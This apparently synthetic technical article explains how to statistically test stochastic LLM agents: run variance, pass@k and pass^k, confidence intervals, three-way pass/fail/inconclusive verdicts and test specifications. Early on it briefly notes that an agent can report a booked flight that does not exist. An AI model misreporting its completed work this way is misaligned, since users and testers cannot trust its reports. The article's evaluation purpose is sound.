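# Statistical testing of stochastic LLM agents: pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts

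## Why a single run cannot settle whether an agent works

Statistical testing of LLM agents means running an agent repeatedly on the same task and using the outcomes to judge, with known error rates, whether it works well enough. An LLM agent is a program that connects a large language model (LLM) to tools. The model generates text, and the program reads part of that text as an action, such as a database query, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends. A conventional software test usually needs only one run because the same code with the same input nearly always gives the same output, which is not true of agents.

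Suppose a customer tells a company's support agent that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent can look up the order, issue the refund or pass the ticket to a human. A scenario is this fixed test input together with its customer database and success criterion. A run is one complete execution of the agent on the scenario from a fresh starting state. A grader then marks the run as a success or a failure. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that check whether the database holds a processed refund and a closed ticket. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar refund test and recommends checking the final state of the environment as well as the agent's words, since an agent can report a booked flight when no reservation exists.

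Even if the run succeeds, the agent may hand the ticket to a human and fail when the tester runs the same scenario again without changing anything.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

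T is the temperature. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a support agent with four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token. At T = 1, looking up the order (score 2.5) has a probability of about 64%, escalating the case (1.35) about 20%, asking a question (1.0) about 14% and denying the request (−1.0) about 2%. So this agent starts with something other than the lookup in more than a third of runs.

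Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, because the software then always takes the highest-scoring token, but runs on a shared server often still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated this effect on a small model. Rerunning each text alone changed none of 32,640 token choices, while running the same texts in batches of 32 changed 62 (0.19%), all of them near-ties between the two leading tokens. One changed token can change the rest of the text, and on a set of maths problems, 53.8% of the answers generated in batches differed somewhere from those generated alone.

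A fixed random seed does not help with this, since it controls only the random draw. On some models, the tester cannot set the temperature to 0. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

Tools and machines also add variation. A database may change, a web service may time out, or a container may run out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on the same coding tasks under six resource limits. From the strictest limit to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. This shows how much a score can depend on the machines, although it doesn't measure the spread between identical reruns, because the limits were varied deliberately. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the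 time of day but has not formally measured the effect.

An agent can behave differently from run to run even when its tools are deterministic. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, and ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1. Runs still differed in which tools the agents called and, more often, in the arguments they supplied. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

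Early differences between runs matter because later steps build on them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 in which the same coding agent was asked to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

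### How large the variation is

That example comes from the largest study of the question so far. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the solutions. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds (the programs that supply a model with instructions and tools) and ran every pair at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, giving twelve configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 recorded runs, or trajectories.

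Researchers usually run a benchmark once and publish the score. When each configuration was run ten times, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where one agent, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and from 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. These estimates are rough because each configuration has only ten scores. They are weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation, but strong evidence that it does not make agents repeatable.

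If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, two single runs of that same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Published improvements are often of that size.

A benchmark score also hides most of the instability, because lucky successes on some tasks partly offset unlucky failures on others. One of the agents, the model DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. The difference, 37.4%, is the chance that five runs on a randomly chosen task would include both successes and failures. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller example, in which the baseline agent ran twice on 100 tasks at temperature 0 and succeeded on 88 and then 91. The totals differ by only three, but 15 tasks changed outcome,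 six from success to failure and nine the other way.

Newer models' scores still vary between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 over three complete reruns, and calls this variation small because the two models kept their ranks. That is fair when two agents are ten points apart, but not very reassuring when they are two points apart or when the tester cares about a single scenario.

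*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task, under fixed settings. The agent received a working program that predicts late flights and had to improve it. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, which is a continuous measure rather than a pass or fail. Excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, using averages of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws. Scoring error explains almost none of this variation, since retraining a delivered program moved its score by about 0.0002. The results cover one task on hosted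 models whose servers may have changed during the study, but a company testing its own agent usually faces the same limits.

### Runs as coin flips

For a scenario with a pass-or-fail grader there is a simple model of all this. Treat each run as the flip of a biased coin that lands on success with probability p. This p is the pass rate, the long-run share of runs that succeed. Nobody can observe it directly. If the agent runs n times, the probability of exactly k successes is

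P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs succeed. The model assumes that p stays the same from run to run and that no run affects another. An outage that hits five runs in a row breaks the second assumption, as does a database that still holds the refund from the previous run.

An agent with p = 0.7 mishandles three refund requests in ten on average. Even if the company would not accept that failure rate, a one-run test passes the agent 70% of the time. Requiring three successes in a row lowers the probability to 0.7³ = 0.343, so the agent still passes about one time in three.

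| True pass rate | Passes one run | Passes three in a row | Passes ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

The table also shows the opposite mistake, which is failing a good agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will fail a test requiring three successes in a row 27% of the time, and one requiring ten in a row about two-thirds of the time. A single success is 1.8 times as likely from a 90% agent as from a 50% agent, so it provides some information, but very little to base a release on.

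### Intervals, p-values and two kinds of error

If the support agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, its observed pass rate is 70%, but its true rate could be higher or lower. A confidence interval is a range for the true rate, calculated at a chosen confidence level, commonly 95%. A tester who used a standard exact method at that level on many agents would get an interval containing the true pass rate at least 95% of the time. This method gives an interval of 35% to 93% for 7 successes in 10 runs and 60% to 79% for 70 in 100. For a single successful run, it gives 2.5% to 100%, which excludes almost no possible pass rates.

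A hypothesis test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a specific claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the support agent's pass rate is 50% or lower. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis covers a range, the tester computes the p-value at the value in that range that fits the data best, which here is 50%. At that pass rate, the probability of seven or more successes in ten is 176/1,024, or 0.17, the same as for seven or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 0.011.

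A common rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05. With ten runs, that takes at least nine successes, since eight give a p-value of 0.055. A single run can never meet this threshold, because even a success gives a p-value of 0.5.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. It can reject a true null hypothesis, which here means accepting an agent whose true pass rate is 50% or lower, and α is the allowed probability of that error. It can also fail to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means missing an agent whose true pass rate is above 50%, and β is the allowed probability of that error. Power is 1 − β, the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size. The nine-of-ten rule accepts a 50% agent only 1.1% of the time, but it accepts a 70% agent only 15% of the time and a 90% agent 74% of the time. So a result of seven out of ten, which does not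 reject the null hypothesis, is no evidence that the agent is bad, because the test had little chance of accepting a 70% agent. More runs raise the power, and Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine full benchmark runs per agent.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't account for how common good agents are to begin with. A p-value of 0.011 therefore doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.1% probability of being true, though people often read it that way. Suppose a team tries 1,000 versions of its agent, of which 900 have a pass rate of 50% and 100 have a pass rate of 70%. Exactly nine successes in ten runs, which gives a p-value of 0.011, will turn up for about 9 of the 900 and about 12 of the 100. The null hypothesis of a 50% pass rate is true for about 42% of the versions with that result.

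### Why there are three verdicts

Suppose the company requires a pass rate of at least 80%. The verdict is pass if the runs are strong evidence that the agent meets the requirement, fail if they are strong evidence that it falls short, and inconclusive if they are compatible with both. Seven successes in 10 would be inconclusive, because the interval runs from 35% to 93%. The exact rule depends on the test and on the error rates the tester has chosen.

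A harness (the software that executes the runs and collects the grades) could report only pass or fail, for example by passing any agent with at least 8 successes in 10 runs. An agent with a true pass rate of 79% should fail, yet it gets 8 or more successes 65% of the time. An agent at 81% should pass, but it falls short of 8 about 29% of the time. A stricter cut-off makes the first error rarer but the second more frequent. Because the two agents produce nearly the same data, any rule passes them nearly equally often. A rule that passes the 79% agent at most 5% of the time must therefore fail the 81% agent almost 95% of the time. For agents this close to the requirement, a verdict limited to pass or fail is in effect a guess. Allowing a third verdict, inconclusive, lets the tester keep both errors rare, but some tests then end without a decision. More runs narrow the range of pass rates for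 which this happens, but no finite number of runs eliminates it.

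## Defining the claim, the run and the error limits before testing

A verdict's error rates hold only if the tester fixes the terms of the test before the first run. These terms are the quantity to judge, the value it must reach, the allowed error rates and the rules for what counts as a run.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an illustrative example of an agent that routes support tickets to teams. On Monday it routes 93% of tickets correctly. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the model, and the agent routes 71% correctly.

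### Choosing the quantity to judge

"Routes 93% of tickets correctly" could mean the pass rate on one scenario, where the agent receives the same ticket repeatedly, the mean pass rate over a fixed suite of, say, 50 tickets, or the mean over every ticket the company receives. The mean over a fixed suite doesn't measure how the agent handles any other tickets. Testing the claim about every ticket requires tickets drawn at random from the real stream, and the uncertainty includes variation between tickets as well as between runs. If the tester draws a new ticket at random for each run, the coin-flip model still applies, with p as the mean over the whole stream.

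Very different agents can also have the same mean. One agent might route each ticket correctly in 93% of runs, while another routes 93% of the tickets correctly in every run and always gets the rest wrong. To tell them apart, the tester has to check how often each agent succeeds on the same ticket over repeated runs.

Two metrics do this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs are independent, a scenario with pass rate p has pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ. The standard estimator for pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents. With c successes in n runs, the estimators are

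pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimators for pass@k and pass^k count the possible sets of k runs among the n recorded ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs and k is 3. Ten runs contain 120 sets of three. One set contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five sets contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

Cubing the observed pass rate instead gives 34.3%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. For an agent whose true pass rate is 70%, the true pass^3 is 34.3%. With ten runs, the counting estimator averages that value, while the cubed estimate averages 38.6%. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

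The counting estimator becomes very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) computes a pass^8 of 2.2% from 8 successes in 10 runs and reads this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. For an agent with a true pass rate of 80%, that chance is 16.8%. With ten runs and k = 8, the estimator can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so a single result is nearly useless. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore requires n to be reasonably large relative to k. It also warns that n must count separate attempts, not test cases within one attempt.

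### What the two metrics tell a company

Pass@k is the right metric when something reliable can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer has automated tests and can retry, while pass^k is right when every attempt reaches a customer. Based on the scores Bjarnason and colleagues measured for DeepSWE-preview, a team that can check its results and make up to five attempts should expect to solve 52.9% of tasks (pass@5), but one that needs five correct attempts in a row should expect to get them on only 15.5% (pass^5).

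The choice of success measure can reverse a ranking. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra (65.4% against 58.3%) and solved more of the tasks at least once (91% against 71%). But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs, while GPT-5.4 solved only 128 that consistently.

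These plain counts are safer to use than the pass^20 scores in the same study. Li and colleagues raise each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, because the counting estimator gives zero for any task with a failure. With 20 runs, the resulting estimate is badly biased. For a task with a true pass rate of 80%, it averages about 6%, but the true pass^20 is 1.2%. The published scores also seem to mix methods. Claude Opus 5's score of 47.53% is exactly its share of tasks solved in all 20 runs (241 of 507), while GPT-6 Astra's score of 46.89% is higher than its share of 45.6%.

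For a suite, the tester must compute either metric for each task and then average the results. Raising DeepSWE-preview's mean pass rate of 34.4% to the fifth power gives 0.5%, far below its measured pass^5 of 15.5%, because some tasks are easy for it and others nearly impossible. For a single scenario with independent runs, pass^k needs no separate test, because requiring three successes in a row with 90% probability is the same as requiring a pass rate of 96.5%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that runs are often not independent in practice.

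### Setting the limits from costs

The required pass rate θ can be set by comparing the agent with whatever it would replace. Suppose a person routes tickets for $0.80 each and gets 97% right, the agent costs $0.10 per ticket, and each misrouted ticket costs $10 to fix. The agent saves $70 per 100 tickets, enough to fix 7 extra mistakes. It breaks even at 97% − 7% = 90%, so θ = 90%.

The margin δ is the smallest drop in pass rate that would change the decision. At 1,000 tickets a day, each percentage point of pass rate is worth $100 a day. If the company would hold back a new version only for a loss of at least $500 a day, δ is 5 points.

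The meanings of α and β depend on the null hypothesis, so the tester has to state it first. Bhardwaj defines α as the limit on the chance of failing an agent that meets the requirement, but then states a theorem in which α limits the chance of passing an agent that falls short. These two errors affect different people and have different consequences. Here, the null hypothesis is that the new version is at least 5 points worse than the old one. α is then the allowed chance of passing such a version, and β is the allowed chance of not passing a version that is as good as the old one.

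Suppose a wrongly passed version runs for 30 days before anyone notices, at a cost of $15,000, and wrongly holding back a good version costs $2,000 in delay and investigation. If one new version in five is 5 points worse and the rest are unchanged, the expected cost of mistakes per release is

0.2 × α × $15,000 + 0.8 × β × $2,000 = $3,000α + $1,600β

Lower error limits need more runs. Say each extra test ticket costs $1.20, mostly to have a person label the correct team. With an old version at 93%, cutting β from 20% to 10% while α stays at 5% takes about 125 more tickets, or $150, and saves $160, so it is barely worth it. Then cutting α from 5% to 1% would take about 230 more tickets, or $280, and save only $120. An α of 5% and a β of 10% are therefore sensible limits here. The inputs are guesses, but people can debate a guess of $15,000 more usefully than whether 5% is strict enough.

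### Why the limits must come first

A tester who chooses θ after seeing the results can always set it just below the lower end of the confidence interval. Every agent then passes, however bad it is, so the chance of a wrong pass is 100% instead of 5%. A tester who plans for α = 5% but would accept a p-value of 0.08, because 10% is also a common limit, is running a 10% test. If an agent falls short on five unrelated measures, each tested at 5%, the chance that at least one gives a wrong pass is 23%, and reporting only that measure hides the agent's failures on the others.

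Testers can still examine the data more closely. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) labels any analysis outside its written plan as exploratory, which is good practice. An exploratory finding can become the claim for the next test, which uses new runs.

### Keeping runs independent and alike

The coin-flip model assumes that runs are independent and have a constant pass rate, but the wording can vary between runs. Li and colleagues, for example, use a language model to play the customer, and its phrasing changes from run to run. This variation doesn't violate the assumptions as long as every run draws from the same distribution of phrasings. The pass rate is then an average over those phrasings.

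Leftover state, such as a ticket that an earlier run closed, is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database and open a separate tool session for each attempt, so that attempts share no records, cached tool results or side effects. An agent with memory may also look up its answer from an earlier run, so the tester should clear the memory or restore the same saved copy before each run.

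A cache that returns stored responses to repeated requests is worse still, because it turns ten runs into one. A 70% agent would then score ten out of ten in 70% of tests, when the true chance is 2.8%. The tester has to switch such a cache off. (Prompt caching, which only reuses the processing of the input, is harmless because the model still generates a new response.)

Running many copies of an agent at once can itself cause failures. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain, one model hit a limit of 20 requests per minute. The environment treated each failed call as a decision to order nothing and logged a rule violation against the agent. The failures stopped once the harness respected the limit. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing time and memory limits raised pass rates on a coding benchmark by 5 to 10 points. Test results therefore apply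 to the production service only if the test uses the same limits.

Changes on the provider's side can also distort the results. If half the runs of the ticket-routing agent happen before the Wednesday update and half after, the observed pass rate will be around 82%, which is not the agent's pass rate either before or after the update. If the tester runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Wednesday, the effect of the update will be mistaken for an effect of the new version. The remedy is to run both versions on the same tickets, interleaved in random order. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to speed up scientific programs, applies the same idea to timing by running the original and modified programs alternately on the same machine.

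Interleaving makes the comparison fair, but the pass rates still mix two models. The harness should therefore also record the model version, settings, prompt, tools, resource limits and time of every run, and use a fixed, dated model version where the provider offers one. It should also log which model actually answered, because Anthropic's Claude Code can move a session to an older model when a safety classifier flags a request, according to *Accelerate Bench*.

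### Timeouts and infrastructure errors

Some runs end without a normal result, and the tester needs a rule for them that doesn't depend on how they would have turned out. A sensible rule is to score every failure the agent caused and replace only the runs that failed for other reasons. In *Accelerate Bench*, wrong output and running out of memory count as failures, while a lost cloud machine leads to a replacement run, whose result is final. Runs that time out should still be graded, since the agent may have already finished the work. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 11.8% of graded timeouts passed. In *InfraBench* (2026), an agent that damages its environment so badly that the grader cannot run gets zero and no second try.

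Silently dropping such runs can change a verdict. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent routes 80 tickets correctly, misroutes 8 and times out on 12. Its pass rate is 80%, but without the timeouts it is 80 out of 88, or 91%, which is above the required 90%. In *Accelerate Bench*, a provider's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 3 of 32 tasks. The model scored 59.4% with those tasks counted as failures and 65.6% without them. pytest-probability, a plugin for the Python testing tool pytest, avoids this problem by reporting successes as a fraction of all runs and marking errors separately.

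*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a harness graded only conversations with certain endings and recorded the rest as failures. Correcting this raised the agent's score from 0.30 to 0.43.

Even genuine outages can bias the result. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its successful runs take two minutes and its failing runs ten, and there is a 2% chance of an outage each minute. Outages interrupt a larger share of the failing runs because those runs last longer, so about 82.5% of the completed runs are successes. Replacing the interrupted runs doesn't fix this, because the replacements are subject to the same outages.

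It is best to lose few runs and to report how many were lost. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports coverage, the share of planned runs that were scored, which was 2,062 of 2,073 in one set of experiments. If some runs still can't be scored after a rerun, *AGIBenchmark* calculates the result twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. With 11 of 2,073 runs missing, the two results differ by about half a percentage point. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems, in which case the two results would differ by 4.6 percentage points.

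Retries need the same care because retrying ordinary failures inflates the pass rate. If the harness gave an agent with a 70% pass rate a second try after each ordinary failure, its apparent pass rate would be 91%, which is its pass@2. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) retries only infrastructure failures and reports results with and without the retries.

### A test specification for the ticket-routing agent

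| Item | Fixed before the first run |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over all tickets the company receives, the new version routes at least 90% correctly and is less than 5 points worse than the old version |
| Scenarios and runs | 450 tickets drawn at random from last month; one run of each version per ticket |
| Success | Within 60 seconds, the ticket is in the queue that a person marked as correct beforehand; code makes the comparison, and a second person relabels a sample to estimate labelling errors |
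| Required pass rate and margin | θ = 90%; δ = 5 points |
| Limit on wrong passes | α = 5% for a version below 90%, and 5% for one that is at least 5 points worse than the old version |
| Limit on wrong fails | 5% for each part of the claim, if that part is true |
| Limit on missed passes | β = 10% on the 90% requirement for a version with a true rate of 95%; β = 10% on the comparison for a version equal to an old one at 93% |
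| Starting state | Restored ticket database, empty agent memory, response cache off |
| Order | Old and new versions interleaved at random, below the provider's rate limit |
| Record for every run | Model version that answered, settings, prompt, tools, resource limits, start time, full log |
| Scored as failures | Wrong queue, no queue, invalid tool call, crash caused by the agent, timeout with the ticket not in the correct queue |
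| Infrastructure errors | One replacement run, whose result counts; if that is lost too, the run is unscored |
| Unscored runs | Compute the verdict with all of them as failures and again with all as successes; if the verdicts differ, the result is inconclusive |
| Model update during the test | Set aside all runs and start again |
| Other analyses | Exploratory; they cannot change the verdict |

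## Testing one agent against a required pass rate

One part of that specification, that the new version routes at least 90% of tickets correctly, compares one agent with a fixed number. The tester computes an interval for the pass rate from the runs and checks whether it lies entirely above the required rate θ, lies entirely below it or contains it. The result can depend on which interval the tester uses, and the usual textbook formula is least reliable for agents that nearly always succeed.

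In Bhardwaj's example, the required pass rate is 85%, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs.

### The textbook interval

If k of n runs succeed, the observed pass rate is p̂ = k/n, and the normal interval is

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far p̂ typically falls from the true rate. For 45 passes out of 50, the standard error is 0.042 and the interval is 81.7% to 98.3%.

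If all 50 runs succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that the agent never fails. With 49 successes, the interval runs from 94.1% to an impossible 101.9%. Good agents often produce such results. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% succeeds in every run in 36% of 20-run tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a 20-question benchmark, where agents spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter.

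Even when the normal interval looks reasonable, its coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true rate) is often below the stated 95%. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests of each rate at several sample sizes. With 100 observations per test, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

That figure is an average over all pass rates, and coverage is worse near 100%. For an agent with a true pass rate of 95% and 100 runs, the binomial formula gives a coverage of 87.7%. Nearly all the misses are intervals that lie entirely above 95%, which occur in the 11.8% of tests where at least 98 runs succeed. So a tester who requires 95%, and passes any agent whose interval lies above that, would pass an agent just short of the requirement nearly 12% of the time, instead of the intended rate of about 2.5%.

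### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval fixes the standard error. Instead of computing it from the observed rate, it asks of each possible true rate p whether p̂ lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error computed at p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval contains every p that meets this condition. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

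[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which at 95% confidence is like adding about two successes and two failures to the data. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every run passes or every run fails. For 45 passes in 50 runs, the interval is 78.6% to 95.7%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact method behind the intervals quoted earlier for 7 successes in 10 runs. It uses binomial probabilities and no normal approximation. Let a be the error allowed on each side, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The lower limit is the pass rate at which k or more successes would have probability a, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have probability a. Both limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. If B(a; x, y) is the value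 below which a share a of the Beta(x, y) distribution lies, then

lower = B(a; k, n − k + 1)  and  upper = B(1 − a; k + 1, n − k)

The lower limit is 0% if no run succeeds, and the upper limit is 100% if every run succeeds. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the interval is 78.2% to 96.7%.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the pass rate before the runs, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The 95% credible interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile. For 45 passes in 50 runs, that is 78.6% to 95.6%. Given the prior and these results, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the interval. People often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

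| Method | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.7% to 98.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 78.6% to 95.7% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 78.2% to 96.7% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 78.6% to 95.6% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

The three better methods give nearly the same lower limit, which determines whether an agent passes. The normal interval's lower limit is about three points too high for 45 successes and seven points too high for 50.

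### What the simulations recommend

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger simulation with twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 repetitions of each setting. Besides the methods above, it covered the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior adds half a success and half a failure where the uniform prior adds one of each. It also covered the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the recorded runs and measures how much their average varies. These are the average coverages of the 95% intervals:

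| Observations | Normal | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The bootstrap is no better than the normal interval, because resampling from fifty successes can only give fifty successes again. Arawjo's figures for the normal interval are lower than those of Bowyer and colleagues, probably because seven of Arawjo's twelve pass rates are within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%.

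Both studies recommend the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Beta posterior equally good. Arawjo found the Jeffreys interval about as accurate as Wilson but prefers a non-Bayesian method, for consistency with the rest of the paper's software package. Neither study favours Clopper-Pearson, because it is wider than necessary on average. In Arawjo's simulation, Clopper-Pearson intervals averaged 23.0 points wide, against 20.9 for Wilson, and covered the true rate 97.6% of the time.

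This is good advice for error bars on a chart. For a verdict with a stated error limit, though, the worst case matters more than the average, because the tester doesn't know the agent's true pass rate. In Arawjo's worst setting, coverage was 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson, 90.8% for Wilson, 89.0% for Jeffreys and 16.6% for the normal interval. The Beta posterior's interval also has low coverage at some pass rates. If an agent with a true rate of 98% fails once in ten runs, the interval ends at 97.7%, so with ten runs it misses the true rate about 18% of the time.

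### When every run succeeds

A perfect record has a particularly simple exact bound. If the agent fails with probability f, it succeeds in all n runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence on one side:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of runs works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 50 successes in 50 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and the shortcut gives 6%. At the same confidence level, showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995.

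The beta formula gives the same bound. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tests changes in pass-or-fail results with the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which is the a-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). When every run passes (k = n), that quantile is a^(1/n). For the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, a is 2.5%, so the shortcut becomes 3.7/n.

### The three-way rule

Bhardwaj's rule computes a Wilson interval at confidence level 1 − α and compares it with the required pass rate:

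- pass if the lower limit is at or above θ
- fail if the upper limit is below θ
- inconclusive otherwise

This is the same as running two tests, each of which looks in only one direction. By the definition of the Wilson interval, its lower limit is at or above θ exactly when

(p̂ − θ) / √(θ(1 − θ)/n) ≥ z

That is the standard large-sample test of the null hypothesis that the pass rate is at most θ. A pass verdict means rejecting this hypothesis, and a fail verdict means rejecting the opposite one, that the pass rate is at least θ. With a 95% interval, z is 1.96, so each test has an error rate of about 2.5%, or α/2. A tester who accepts a 5% rate for each error, as in the ticket-routing specification, should therefore use a 90% interval. A 95% interval would be stricter than the specification requires and would produce more inconclusive verdicts.

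In Bhardwaj's example, the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs in tests of three different sizes. The recomputed results are:

| Runs | Successes | 95% Wilson interval | Standard errors above 85% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | 0.99 | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 1.40 | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | 1.98 | Pass |

With one fewer success, 179, the 200-run test would have been inconclusive. Bhardwaj gives the lower limit as 85.3%, which makes the pass look a little safer than it is. The three rows also have to be separate tests, each with its number of runs chosen in advance. A tester who starts with 50 runs and adds more until the agent passes has a higher error rate, which stopping rules have to correct for.

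*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Australian clinical policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. The verdict was undecided because the interval included the required rate of 95%. At the same score, it would take about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%. If two of the 127 correct answers had been marked wrong, the interval would have been 85.3% to 94.9% and the verdict would have been a fail.

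### How often the rule decides

To see what the rule does in practice, it helps to turn it into cut-offs. With 50 runs and a required rate of 85%, the agent passes with 48 or more successes and fails with 37 or fewer. Anything from 38 to 47 is inconclusive. The binomial formula then gives the probability of each verdict for any true pass rate:

| True pass rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
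| 70% | 0.0% | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 18.6% |
| 85% | 1.4% | 95.6% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 11.2% | 88.7% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 54.1% | 45.9% | 0.0% |
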